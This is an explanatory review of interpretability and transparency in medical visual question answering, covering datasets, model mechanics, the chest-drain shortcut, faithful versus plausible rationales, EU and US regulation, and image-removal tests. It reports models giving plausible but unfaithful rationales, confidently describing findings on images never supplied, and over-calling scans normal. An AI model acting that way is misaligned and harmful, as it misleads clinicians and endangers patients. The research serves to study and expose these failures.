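# Interpretability and Transparency of Medical Visual Question Answering Systems

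## How a medical visual question answering system produces an answer

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a medical image. The image may be an X-ray, a CT or MRI slice, a photograph of the skin or a microscope view of tissue. The question may be anything a clinician would want to ask about the image, such as which organ it shows, where a mass lies or whether a bone is broken. Most earlier software for medical images could only check for a fixed list of diseases. Public competitions in medical VQA began in 2018. *Medical Visual Question Answering* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field's first years, lists the uses researchers hoped for, including a second opinion for radiologists and quick replies to questions that referring doctors otherwise phone in.

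Medical visual question answering systems answer in text, and most give no reliable account of how they reached their answers. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reached a particular answer. Transparency is broader and covers what developers disclose about a system's training data, tests, limits and the basis of its answers. Both depend on how the system works, because the way it generates text limits how far its explanations can be trusted.

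### The questions and the datasets

Researchers train and compare systems on collections of images with questions and reference answers. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, or four lettered options, while open questions take free text. A simple program can mark closed answers by looking for the right word or letter, but marking open answers requires a method that accepts different wordings. Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2025), in *RadImageNet-VQA*, used a second language model to mark open answers and found that it agreed with human reviewers on 90.6% of a sample of 380 answers.

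Lin and colleagues describe three small datasets that have served as the field's standard tests. VQA-RAD has 315 radiology images of the head, chest and abdomen with 3,515 question–answer pairs. Clinicians wrote the questions that occurred to them as they looked at the images. SLAKE has 642 images and about 14,000 pairs. It also includes outlines of organs and lesions and a small store of medical facts, so some of its questions ask what an organ does. PathVQA has 4,998 pathology images and 32,799 pairs derived from captions in textbooks and online libraries. About half of its questions are open-ended, and its yes-or-no answers split almost evenly, 8,145 to 8,189.

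*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a far larger dataset for chest X-rays, with about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 studies. The language model GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports without seeing the images. About 36% of the questions ask whether a finding is present, a similar share ask what is absent, and 21% ask which diseases could explain what the X-ray shows.

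The older datasets have known defects. Google's researchers left PathVQA out of the training data for the medical model described in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) because they doubted the dataset's quality. They also replaced VQA-RAD's original split into training and test questions, in which some images appeared in both parts.

### From a list of answers to generated text

Until a few years ago most medical VQA systems chose from a list. Sharma, Purushotham and Reddy (2021), in *MedFuseNet*, built a typical one in four parts. An image network turns the picture into a vector (a list of numbers), a language network turns the question into another vector, a fusion step combines the two, and a last part picks the answer:

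$$\tilde{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \mid v, q; \Theta)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $\Theta$ the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and $\mathcal{A}$ the list of allowed answers. The system calculates a probability for each allowed answer and returns the most probable one. Fusion was the computationally demanding step. Letting every number in a 1,024-number image vector interact with every number in a question vector of the same length, with an output of 512 numbers, takes more than 500 million parameters, so Sharma and colleagues used an approximation that needed fewer. They also built a version that wrote its answer word by word, which was unusual in medical work at the time. A system that can only choose from a list cannot give an answer missing from that list or state a reason for its choice.

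A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and generates its answer as text, without needing a list of possible answers to choose from. According to Butsanets and colleagues, the usual design connects an image encoder to a large language model through a small adapter. Such a model can take a question in any phrasing and will write out reasons for its answer when asked.

MedGemma is the best-documented family of medical models. In January 2026, Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced an update in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, with better support for CT, MRI and locating anatomical features on chest X-rays. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* announced the current version in December 2026. It is built on Google's general model Gemma 4 and comes in two sizes, the smaller of which can run offline on a phone. LLaVA-Med, an older open medical model,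 is still used in comparisons. Butsanets and colleagues tested its version 1.5 alongside GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. Medical training helped less than one might expect. A general model, InternVL3.5-14B, had the best average score on their CT and MRI questions, at 63.6%. Medical models led only on some types of question, such as open questions that ask for the disease, where MedGemma came first with 30.6%.

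### From pixels and words to an answer

In the first MedGemma, for example, the software resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels, and an image encoder divides it into a grid of small square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels on a side, the grid has 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and then adjusts every vector using the others, so the vector for a patch of lung also contains information about the ribs and chest wall around it. Google made this encoder by further training a general one, SigLIP, on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text. In all but about 635,000 of those pairs, the image was a small piece of a microscope slide.

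A tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, and each token also gets a vector. The adapter converts the image vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The model then works on a single sequence containing both the image and question vectors.

That row passes through many layers. In each of them the positions in the row exchange information through an operation called attention:

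$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For each position, the model multiplies the current vector by three matrices learned in training to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{T}$ contains a score for every pair of positions, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax function then turns each position's scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The position's new vector is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights.

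An attention weight is the share that one position's value has in the new vector at another position. Suppose the position that is about to produce the answer has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches, one on the edge of the lung, one on the heart and one in a blank corner. If we ignore all other positions, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A single weight in one layer is weak evidence of how much a patch contributed to the answer, because the model runs several of these operations in parallel in every layer, and after the first layer each vector already mixes information from many positions.

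After the last layer the model converts the vector at the end of the row into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the row and runs the model again to get the next. The probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid v, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid v, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

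*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual first stage of training, which uses example answers, for a model that NVIDIA built to write out its reasoning. This stage adjusts the model so that each token of an example text becomes more probable, given the image and the tokens before it. It rewards text that resembles the examples, but does not check whether the model's stated reasons describe the computation that took place.

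With an open model, anyone can read these probabilities. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open VLMs whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first token of the reply. On X-rays labeled as showing a pneumothorax, the medical model Lingshu gave "yes" an average share of 0.715. Qwen2.5-VL, the general model Lingshu is based on, gave it 0.026.

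Kale and Bajwa told the models to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain. The explanation cannot have produced the answer, because the models generated the answer first and every later word depended on it. In a chain of thought, a model writes its reasoning step by step before the answer, so the answer can depend on those steps. It does not have to, because the model can still draw directly on the image and the question.

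### Four routes to the same "yes"

Suppose a patient with a pneumothorax has a chest drain, a flexible plastic tube that lets the air out, but some air remains. The patient's X-ray shows the drain and the edge of the lung, which appears as a thin line a little way in from the ribs. Someone gives the X-ray to a medical VQA system and asks, "Is there a pneumothorax?" The system correctly answers "yes".

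The system could have based that answer on the lung edge, which is the sign a radiologist would look for. A system that relied on the lung edge would also do well on patients who have no drain.

The drain could have led to the same answer just as easily. Doctors use drains to treat pneumothorax, so the two often appear in the same images. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports that more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases in one dataset had a drain. A drain is also much easier to see than a faint line. Earlier research found this shortcut in image classifiers that produced no text. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewing one classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist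 then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as with or without a drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The overall AUC of 0.87 had hidden the difference because 80% of the positive cases had drains. The classifier therefore did worse on the cases that are more dangerous for patients, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

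Results for newer models vary. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of MedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text. The classifiers scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, only a small gap. But three of the five "no drain" images they inspected contained drains, which makes the comparison hard to trust. Qwen2.5-VL, which generates text, reported a drain in about half of the 150 pneumothorax images that Kale and Bajwa showed it but detected a pneumothorax in none of them, so the drain shortcut does not explain its failure.

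A generative model can also learn the shortcut from chest tube to pneumothorax through its training text, which the old classifiers could not do. Myronenko and colleagues print a sample of their training text, a hospital report that a language model has rewritten as step-by-step reasoning. It describes a chest tube as a sign of an earlier procedure on the right lung, and a few sentences later reports a small pneumothorax on the right. Enough examples like this could make "pneumothorax" a likely continuation of "chest tube" even where no lung edge is visible.

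An answer may also come from a language prior, which is a tendency to answer based on how the question is worded, whatever the image shows. Kale and Bajwa tested HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL. Under their standard wording, it found 1 of 432 lung nodules. When they demanded a one-word answer, it said "yes" to 79% of the same images. It also said "yes" to far more images without a nodule, so its ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. On some datasets, such habits can produce correct answers. When Butsanets and colleagues removed the images from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, models still got between 11.5% and 33% of the answers right.

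Finally, "yes" may have been the most common answer in training, which can make a model lean towards it under any wording. The near-even split between "yes" and "no" answers in PathVQA guards against this. Models often lean towards one answer. Kale and Bajwa balanced their questions so that exactly half had the answer "yes", and Lingshu answered "yes" 49% of the time, MedGemma 42%, HuatuoGPT-Vision 15% and Qwen2.5-VL 9%. Training frequency is only one possible cause. When Butsanets and colleagues asked whether scans showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8%, far worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that safety training had made both models too likely to call a scan normal.

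All four routes end in the same correct token, and several can add to the probability of "yes" at once. A benchmark that marks only the answer gives them equal credit. On 200 ReXVQA cases, MedGemma scored 83.84% and the best of three radiology residents scored 77.27%, but these scores don't show which routes produced the answers. If the next patient has a visible lung edge but no drain, a system that relies on the drain will miss the pneumothorax.

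### Faithful, plausible and grounded

The system may also give a rationale, a text that it presents as the reason for its answer. People often confuse three properties that a rationale can have. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. An answer or a rationale is grounded if it depends on the relevant evidence in the image. For the imagined patient, that evidence is the lung edge. The drain is also in the image, but it is evidence of treatment and would look the same the day after the lung had fully expanded again.

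A rationale can sound plausible without describing the image or the reason for the answer. Suppose the wording of the question produced the answer "yes", and the system then writes, "A thin pleural line is visible on the right, with no lung markings beyond it." The sentence is convincing because radiologists write that way, but the system would have written it about any other patient's X-ray, and the line it mentions had no part in the answer. Kale and Bajwa collected real rationales of this type for the answer "no". HuatuoGPT-Vision, which detected none of 432 pneumothoraces under their standard wording, often wrote that the lung fields were "well-expanded", and neither it nor Qwen2.5-VL expressed any doubt.

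A rationale can be faithful without having any other merit. If the system relied on how common an answer is and wrote "Yes, because that is the usual answer to questions of this kind", the rationale would accurately describe how the system reached its answer. But no clinician would accept that reason, and it isn't based on the X-ray.

An explanation can be grounded without being faithful or convincing. Suppose the system answers "yes" because of the drain, then writes, "There is a pale curved line near the ribs." This sentence depends on the relevant evidence, since painting out the lung edge changes it. But it is unfaithful because the answer came from the drain, and unconvincing because a fold of skin or the border of the shoulder blade can look like such a line.

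A rationale that is plausible and grounded but unfaithful should worry a clinician most. In the drain example, the system answers "yes" because of the drain, then describes the lung edge correctly and in good radiological prose. A doctor who checks the description against the X-ray will find it accurate, but won't learn how the system will answer for a patient who has no drain.

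## Why clinicians need to know how an answer was reached, and what they are told

How much harm an unfaithful rationale does depends on what the doctor wants to do with the answer. Radiology departments have adopted AI cautiously, and *Clinical AI in Radiology* (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026) names opaque decisions as a major barrier to trust. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking. "Opaque" covers several complaints. A doctor who reads "yes, there is a pneumothorax" may want to check the answer against the X-ray, decide whether to treat, or judge whether the system can handle this sort of patient. Later, the same doctor may have to justify the decision or find out why the answer was wrong. These tasks call for different explanations, and only some of them require a faithful one.

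### What a clinician does with an answer

To check an answer against the image, a doctor needs to know what to look for and where. A description such as "a thin line at the top of the right lung, a little way in from the ribs" is enough, whether or not the system used that line to reach its answer. A location also exposes mistakes that a bare answer would hide. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) showed several models an X-ray with a mass at the top of the left lung. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, described a rounded mass but placed it on the right. If the question had only been whether there was a mass, its "yes" would have looked correct.

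Answers that a finding is absent are harder to check because there is no location in the image to point to. To check an answer of "no pneumothorax", a doctor has to search the edges of both lungs, which is work the system was meant to save. Many of the questions in ReXVQA are about absent findings.

To decide whether to act on an answer, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to be right. A system's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. If a system reports a pneumothorax (air around the lung) with a calibrated confidence of 55%, a doctor might order a CT scan, while 98% in a patient who is struggling to breathe might justify a chest drain straight away. The system's average accuracy is a poor substitute because it combines easy and hard cases. The doctor also needs to know how much air there is and what else could look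 the same on the image.

To notice that a case lies outside what the system can do, clinicians need facts about the system, such as the types of image, hospitals and patients on which its developers trained and tested it. A rationale for one answer is a poor source of these facts, because a VLM can write fluently about an image unlike anything in its training data. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed eye specialists during development. In a Thai hospital, poor lighting produced many images that the system could not grade. A doctor there needed to know about the lighting problem, which an explanation of a successful answer would not have included.

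Patients and colleagues want reasons they can weigh, mostly medical ones that a doctor who has looked at the X-ray can give without mentioning the software. The system's own reasons become important when its answer changed the doctor's mind. A colleague who asks why the patient now has a drain will want to hear about the lung edge, not just the software's answer.

A faithful account of how the system reached its answer matters most when investigators are tracing an error. If the system missed a pneumothorax because the patient had no drain, a plausible but false explanation about poor image quality would lead them to fix the wrong problem. Investigators also need a record of the image, the model version and the exact question. The question's wording matters because Kale and Bajwa found that changing the instruction alone can change a model's answers.

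Mall and colleagues organised their explanation tools around three questions that they believe clinicians ask: whether the model can really identify the finding, where on the image the answer comes from, and how far to trust it. The last two correspond closely to checking and deciding. None of the three questions covers whether the developers tested the model on patients like the one being examined.

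### Arguments that explanations are necessary

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and paired the arguments with their rebuttals. They define a black box as a system whose reasons neither patients nor the people treating them can understand. They found no agreement in the literature and no shift towards either side over the six years it covers. Authors who demand explanations often follow the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed explicability as a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Many of their opponents follow the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation.

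One argument for explanations is that doctors are responsible for their decisions and must be able to justify them. On this view, a doctor who cannot see why the system answered "yes" has no justification for relying on it. The problem is worst when the doctor and the system disagree, because the doctor has no reasoning to refute or be convinced by. Some authors fear that doctors would then follow the system to protect themselves from blame.

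Blackman and Veerapen reply that a court or a colleague judges whether the doctor's process was reasonable, and that the system's output is only one part of that process, along with the patient's history, the examination and the image. They reject a popular comparison with MRI scanners, since radiologists do understand the physics of MRI. They instead compare black boxes to clinical guidelines, because about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. This comparison is weaker than they suggest, because guideline panels usually publish their reasons and grade the evidence. A doctor can therefore see which recommendations have little evidence behind them, but can't judge a system's bare "yes" in the same way.

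Some argue that patients cannot consent to treatment if nobody can tell them how the diagnosis was reached. Opponents answer that consent has always required explaining risks and benefits, never mechanism. Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors already make idiopathic diagnoses, which name a condition without a known cause, and diagnoses by exclusion, which they reach by ruling out everything else. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. This seems right, but a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list what the tests ruled out, and a patient can ask about any item on the list.

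They also argue that a system's explanation of its treatment advice is either unnecessary or useless. A doctor who has other information can explain the decision without the system's reasons, and a doctor who has none could not assess them.

The second half of the dilemma does not hold for many questions about images, because recognising a sign takes less skill than finding it. A junior doctor may overlook a faint lung edge but recognise it when someone points it out. An explanation can therefore help a person who would not have reached the answer alone.

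Doctors can often check an answer by looking at the image, which also weakens the case for requiring more than a pointer. A doctor who sees the lung edge can confirm a pneumothorax whether the system relied on the edge, the drain or the wording of the question. A faithful account of how the system reached its answer adds little for that patient, but it matters for the next one, because a system that relied on the drain may fail when there is no drain. Looking does not help much with absent findings, signs too faint for the person checking, or questions about the future, such as whether a nodule will grow.

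Supporters also say that explanations expose errors. Their standard example is a model that predicted the severity of pneumonia and treated asthma as protective, when in fact patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. Anyone who could read the model's rule would have been alarmed. London replies that the model correctly described the risk of death under normal care, and would have learned how dangerous asthma is if it had been given data on treatment. Even if he is right, a doctor using the model to decide whom to send home would have needed to know that it predicted the risk after treatment.

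The chest drain shortcut is a better example for London's side. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist exposed it by examining the classifier's mistakes, not explanations of single answers. Testing can therefore expose a shortcut once somebody suspects it. Explanations might help people suspect it earlier, but that is a weaker claim than saying they make each answer safe.

A similar debate concerns fairness. An opaque system could serve some groups of patients worse without anyone noticing, and supporters of explanations say nobody can verify that such a system's decisions are free of prejudice. Blackman and Veerapen answer that an explainable model trained on poor data has the same problem, and that the remedy is better development and testing. Doctors can rely on that remedy only if developers test the system on each group and publish the results.

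### Arguments that proven accuracy is enough

People who argue that accuracy is enough usually compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribe lithium, paracetamol and metformin, although nobody fully understands how they work, because trials have shown what they do. On this view, doctors should be free to use an AI system on the same terms if equally careful trials have shown that it works.

Critics reply that trial results carry over from one place to another more easily for drugs than for models, because a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model may fail when the scanner, the lighting or the mix of patients changes. One critic adds that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows the factors in that decision, and would hold back if the patient differed too much from those in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen accept this but conclude that a doctor can make the same comparison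 for a black box by comparing the patient with the people in the training data. This requires the developer to describe the data, but not to explain each answer. Treating models like drugs would therefore require a good deal of transparency, since drugs come with trial reports and a leaflet of side effects.

Accurate answers also do not guarantee healthier patients, because people respond to a computer's advice differently than they do to a colleague's advice or their own judgement. Any test that scores the model alone, including nearly all medical VQA benchmarks, misses this effect.

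Blackman and Veerapen's most formal argument concerns cost. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the algorithms that could do a task, $\mathcal{E}$ the explainable ones among them, and $R(f)$ the performance of algorithm $f$. Then

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{E}} R(f) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f)$$

because the best member of a part can never beat the best member of the whole. They conclude that a demand for explainability can cost performance and can never improve it. The inequality is true, but it says little about practice. It allows the two sides to be equal, and it compares the best algorithms that could exist, while developers have to choose among those they can actually find with limited data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that interpretable models can match more complex ones, and her supporters add that they may hold up better in new settings. Nor does the inequality apply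 to an explanation that someone computes from a finished model. Mall and colleagues derive theirs from quantities that their model already calculates, without retraining it, so the answers stay the same.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued instead that existing methods could not reliably explain an individual decision and might falsely reassure a doctor who trusted them. A heatmap may show that a system attended to a region, but not how it interpreted that region. They thought such methods could help developers study a model's general behaviour, but recommended thorough testing on varied groups of patients as the better protection.

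An explanation method for medical VQA can simplify, but it needs evidence that it tracks what the model does, just as physicists know from experiment where the ideal gas law holds. That law ignores most of what real molecules do and still explains why a heated gas expands. A common reply to critics of AI explanations is that all explanations simplify in this way. Blackman and Veerapen find this persuasive, and reject the claim that explanations of AI are impossible in principle. Ghassemi and colleagues, however, were objecting to particular methods, so the reply does not answer their objection.

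Blackman and Veerapen conclude that procedural fairness and European fundamental rights rule out black boxes that decide on their own, but that a black box is acceptable when a clinician makes the decision using everything else available. This compromise depends on the clinician catching the system's mistakes. Yet when they argue that explanations do not reliably help, they cite a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. If so, the clinician is a weaker safeguard than the compromise assumes, with or without explanations.

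### What developers disclose

Both sides of this dispute want developers to publish how they built and tested their systems. A 2021 survey of medical VQA by Lin and colleagues found no work that had measured the interpretability of such systems. Five years later, at least some developers devote part of a technical report to the subject. The report on Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model that answers questions and drafts reports on X-rays and mammograms, is a good example of what developers disclose and what they withhold. Harrison.ai, which makes the model, offers it for research and prohibits its use to guide patient care.

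Mall and colleagues report that they made some 18 million training conversations from about 6.5 million studies, and that they deliberately included extra examples of rare conditions. They withhold the details of the data pipeline, the prompts, the models that generated the conversations and the internal design of Harrison.Rad. Blackman and Veerapen recommend that doctors compare a patient with the people in the training data, but a doctor could not do so from the information that Mall and colleagues provide.

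Other developers have been more open. In its report on the first MedGemma, Google breaks down the data for its image encoder and names a public dataset that it left out. An outsider could suspect the chest drain shortcut from the sample of training text that Myronenko and colleagues printed, but not from a total of 6.5 million studies.

Mall and colleagues report their results in more detail, by body part and type of question, with confidence intervals. On questions with fixed answers, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 79.0% on chest X-rays and 88.8% on bones and joints. It led on diagnosis with 82.0%, while GPT-5.4 was better at naming the correct side of the body, at 88.2% against 85.4%. These figures help a doctor decide which questions to ask, but they do not show whether the model works equally well for women and men, or for the very old.

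The report's summary calls Harrison.Rad 1.5 the only system tested to meet the passing standard in a simulated British radiology examination, but the fuller results show that it passed half of the 16 papers in the current format, as did its predecessor. Harrison.Rad 1.5's median score of 73.5 out of 125 was just above the average pass mark of 73.2, but its mean was 63.5. No outside model passed a paper. However, Mall and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per reply, which is very little for describing an abnormal X-ray. They deserve credit for publishing these settings, which readers need to judge the comparison.

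The scores also depend on how the answers are marked. One question was about what complication had affected a stent in the gullet, and the reference answer was that it had migrated. Harrison.Rad 1.5 answered that the stent had slipped out of place and now lay in the stomach. The automatic marker marked this wrong because it did not recognise the answer as a rewording of "migrated". On a large set of chest X-ray reports, the smaller MedGemma came first under automatic marking with 50.5%. When a language model did the marking, a version of Harrison's system came first with 73.0%, and the same MedGemma scored 61.0%. A hospital that saw only one of these rankings would be misled about how settled the comparison is.

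Mall and colleagues give less space to known failures. They report that Harrison.Rad 1.5+, which may also use the company's other models, does worse on normal X-rays because it tends to describe too much, and that the model does worse on subtle changes between two scans than on obvious ones. But in the cases they print to compare it with rival models, Harrison's system is always correct while the others make mistakes. A doctor can learn from these cases that GPT-5.4 missed a broken wrist bone, but very little about when Harrison.Rad makes mistakes.

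Outside tests fill part of the gap. Mall and colleagues cite one that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, ran in 2025 with the American College of Radiology. Participants rated draft reports from the earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1, clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, against 79.6% for reports written by radiologists. A department could act on a figure like that, but independent evidence about one version may no longer apply when the company releases a new one.

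The report offers heatmaps, an analysis of internal activity and confidence estimates to indicate how an answer was reached. Mall and colleagues describe these methods as exploratory and unvalidated. A doctor who saw such a heatmap next to an answer would need to be told that the method is unvalidated.

### What the law requires

Regulators have so far asked for information about systems more firmly than for explanations of single answers. The European Union's main law on the subject is the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, justifies the law partly by saying that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it and it either is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. Software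 sold to help with diagnosis generally needs such an assessment, so most commercial medical VQA systems would be high-risk. A model released only for research, such as Harrison.Rad 1.5, would not be high-risk on that basis.

Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. They must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients and its ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "when appropriate" or "where applicable". A developer could probably comply by documenting the system well, without explaining individual answers.

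These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older system for years without the information that Article 13 requires.

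The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for the Commission to settle the details. A separate proposal from December 2025 would revise device law and, according to the outlook's medical technology chapter, move some software into lower risk classes. Software that no longer needed an outside assessment would also drop out of the high-risk class.

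Since August 2026, people have had to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Legal 500. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. A hospital may learn something from the summary about the model underneath a medical product, but nothing about how the product reached an answer.

Article 86 of the Act comes closest to a right to explanation. It lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, along with the main elements of the decision. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. The list excludes ordinary diagnostic devices but includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, so a VQA system sold for that purpose could fall under Article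 86. Even then, a hospital could satisfy the request by describing how its staff used the answer, without explaining what happened inside the model.

Some authors find a broader right in the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. Blackman and Veerapen report the objection that the clearest wording appears only in a recital, an introductory passage with no binding force. They see a stronger basis in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires free and informed consent to medical treatment. However, they read this requirement as ruling out only black boxes that decide without a clinician.

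In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and it must not analyse medical images. A medical VQA product that answers questions about X-rays does analyse images, so adding explanations cannot exempt it from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA applies the same rule in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

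In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding guiding principles. The principles recommend that manufacturers tell users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limits, and about its logic when that information is available. For a large VLM, the manufacturer may have no reliable account of that logic.

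## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

Anyone who can send questions to a model can test whether its answers depend on the image, even if nobody can explain how the model works inside. The tester asks the same question with the patient's image and again with a different image or none, then compares the answers. Suppose the question is "Is there a pneumothorax?" and the first X-ray shows one but the second, from another patient, does not. A system that uses the X-rays should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If it gives the same answer whatever image it receives, the answer must come from the wording of the question or from the system's biases.

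### Ways of changing the image

The simplest change is to send the question without the image. A model that receives only the question is called a text-only control, and its score measures how well the questions can be answered from their wording alone. However, removing the image is a crude test of whether a model uses images. A sensible system should decline to answer, and one that answers anyway falls back on a default. If that default is correct for many of the questions, the system will seem not to need the image.

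Many researchers instead supply a picture with no medical content. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses a white square, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses a grey one, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses a black one. Random noise provides some visual structure without meaning. Cutting the X-ray into small squares and shuffling them keeps the local texture but destroys the anatomy. None of these pictures look like normal medical images, so a changed answer may only mean that the input was strange.

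Swapping in another patient's image avoids much of this problem because the model still receives a real X-ray. In a same-label swap, the new patient matches the old one on the finding in question, so the correct answer stays the same. In an opposite-label swap, one patient has the finding and the other does not, so the correct answer reverses. A system that uses the relevant evidence should keep its answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap.

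The experimenter can also black out the region that a radiologist marked as showing the finding, then black out an equal area elsewhere for comparison. For the imagined patient with a chest drain, hiding the lung edge while leaving the drain visible could show whether the answer depends on the lung edge or the drain. Swapping the image often can't show this, because an X-ray without a pneumothorax will often have no drain either.

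### Answers about images that were never supplied

For *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models without the images and without saying that they were missing. They counted a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, and they used GPT-5 to judge this. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since been released, so the figures describe an earlier generation.

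On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5 wrote a normal report on a nonexistent chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a nonexistent MRI scan and named the artery involved.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, using a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. The model reported diseases more often than normal results, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The test is much like a failed upload, which could lead a hospital system to report a disease without having seen an image.

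Asadi and colleagues then tested four models with and without images on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

This ratio makes the models look more independent of the images than they are, because it counts lucky guesses. On evenly split yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. The average also hides large differences. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 correctly without images, or 32%, against 68.8% with them, so it kept less than half of its accuracy. This doesn't fit the researchers' claim that, for every model on every benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

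They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier VLMs, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The comparison with radiologists is a poor measure of skill at reading X-rays, because the model had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers and the radiologists had not. But it does show that the text of ReXVQA contains patterns that predict the correct option. Asadi and colleagues suggest that language models leave regularities in the benchmark questions they write, and GPT-4o wrote the questions in ReXVQA. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can read chest X-rays.

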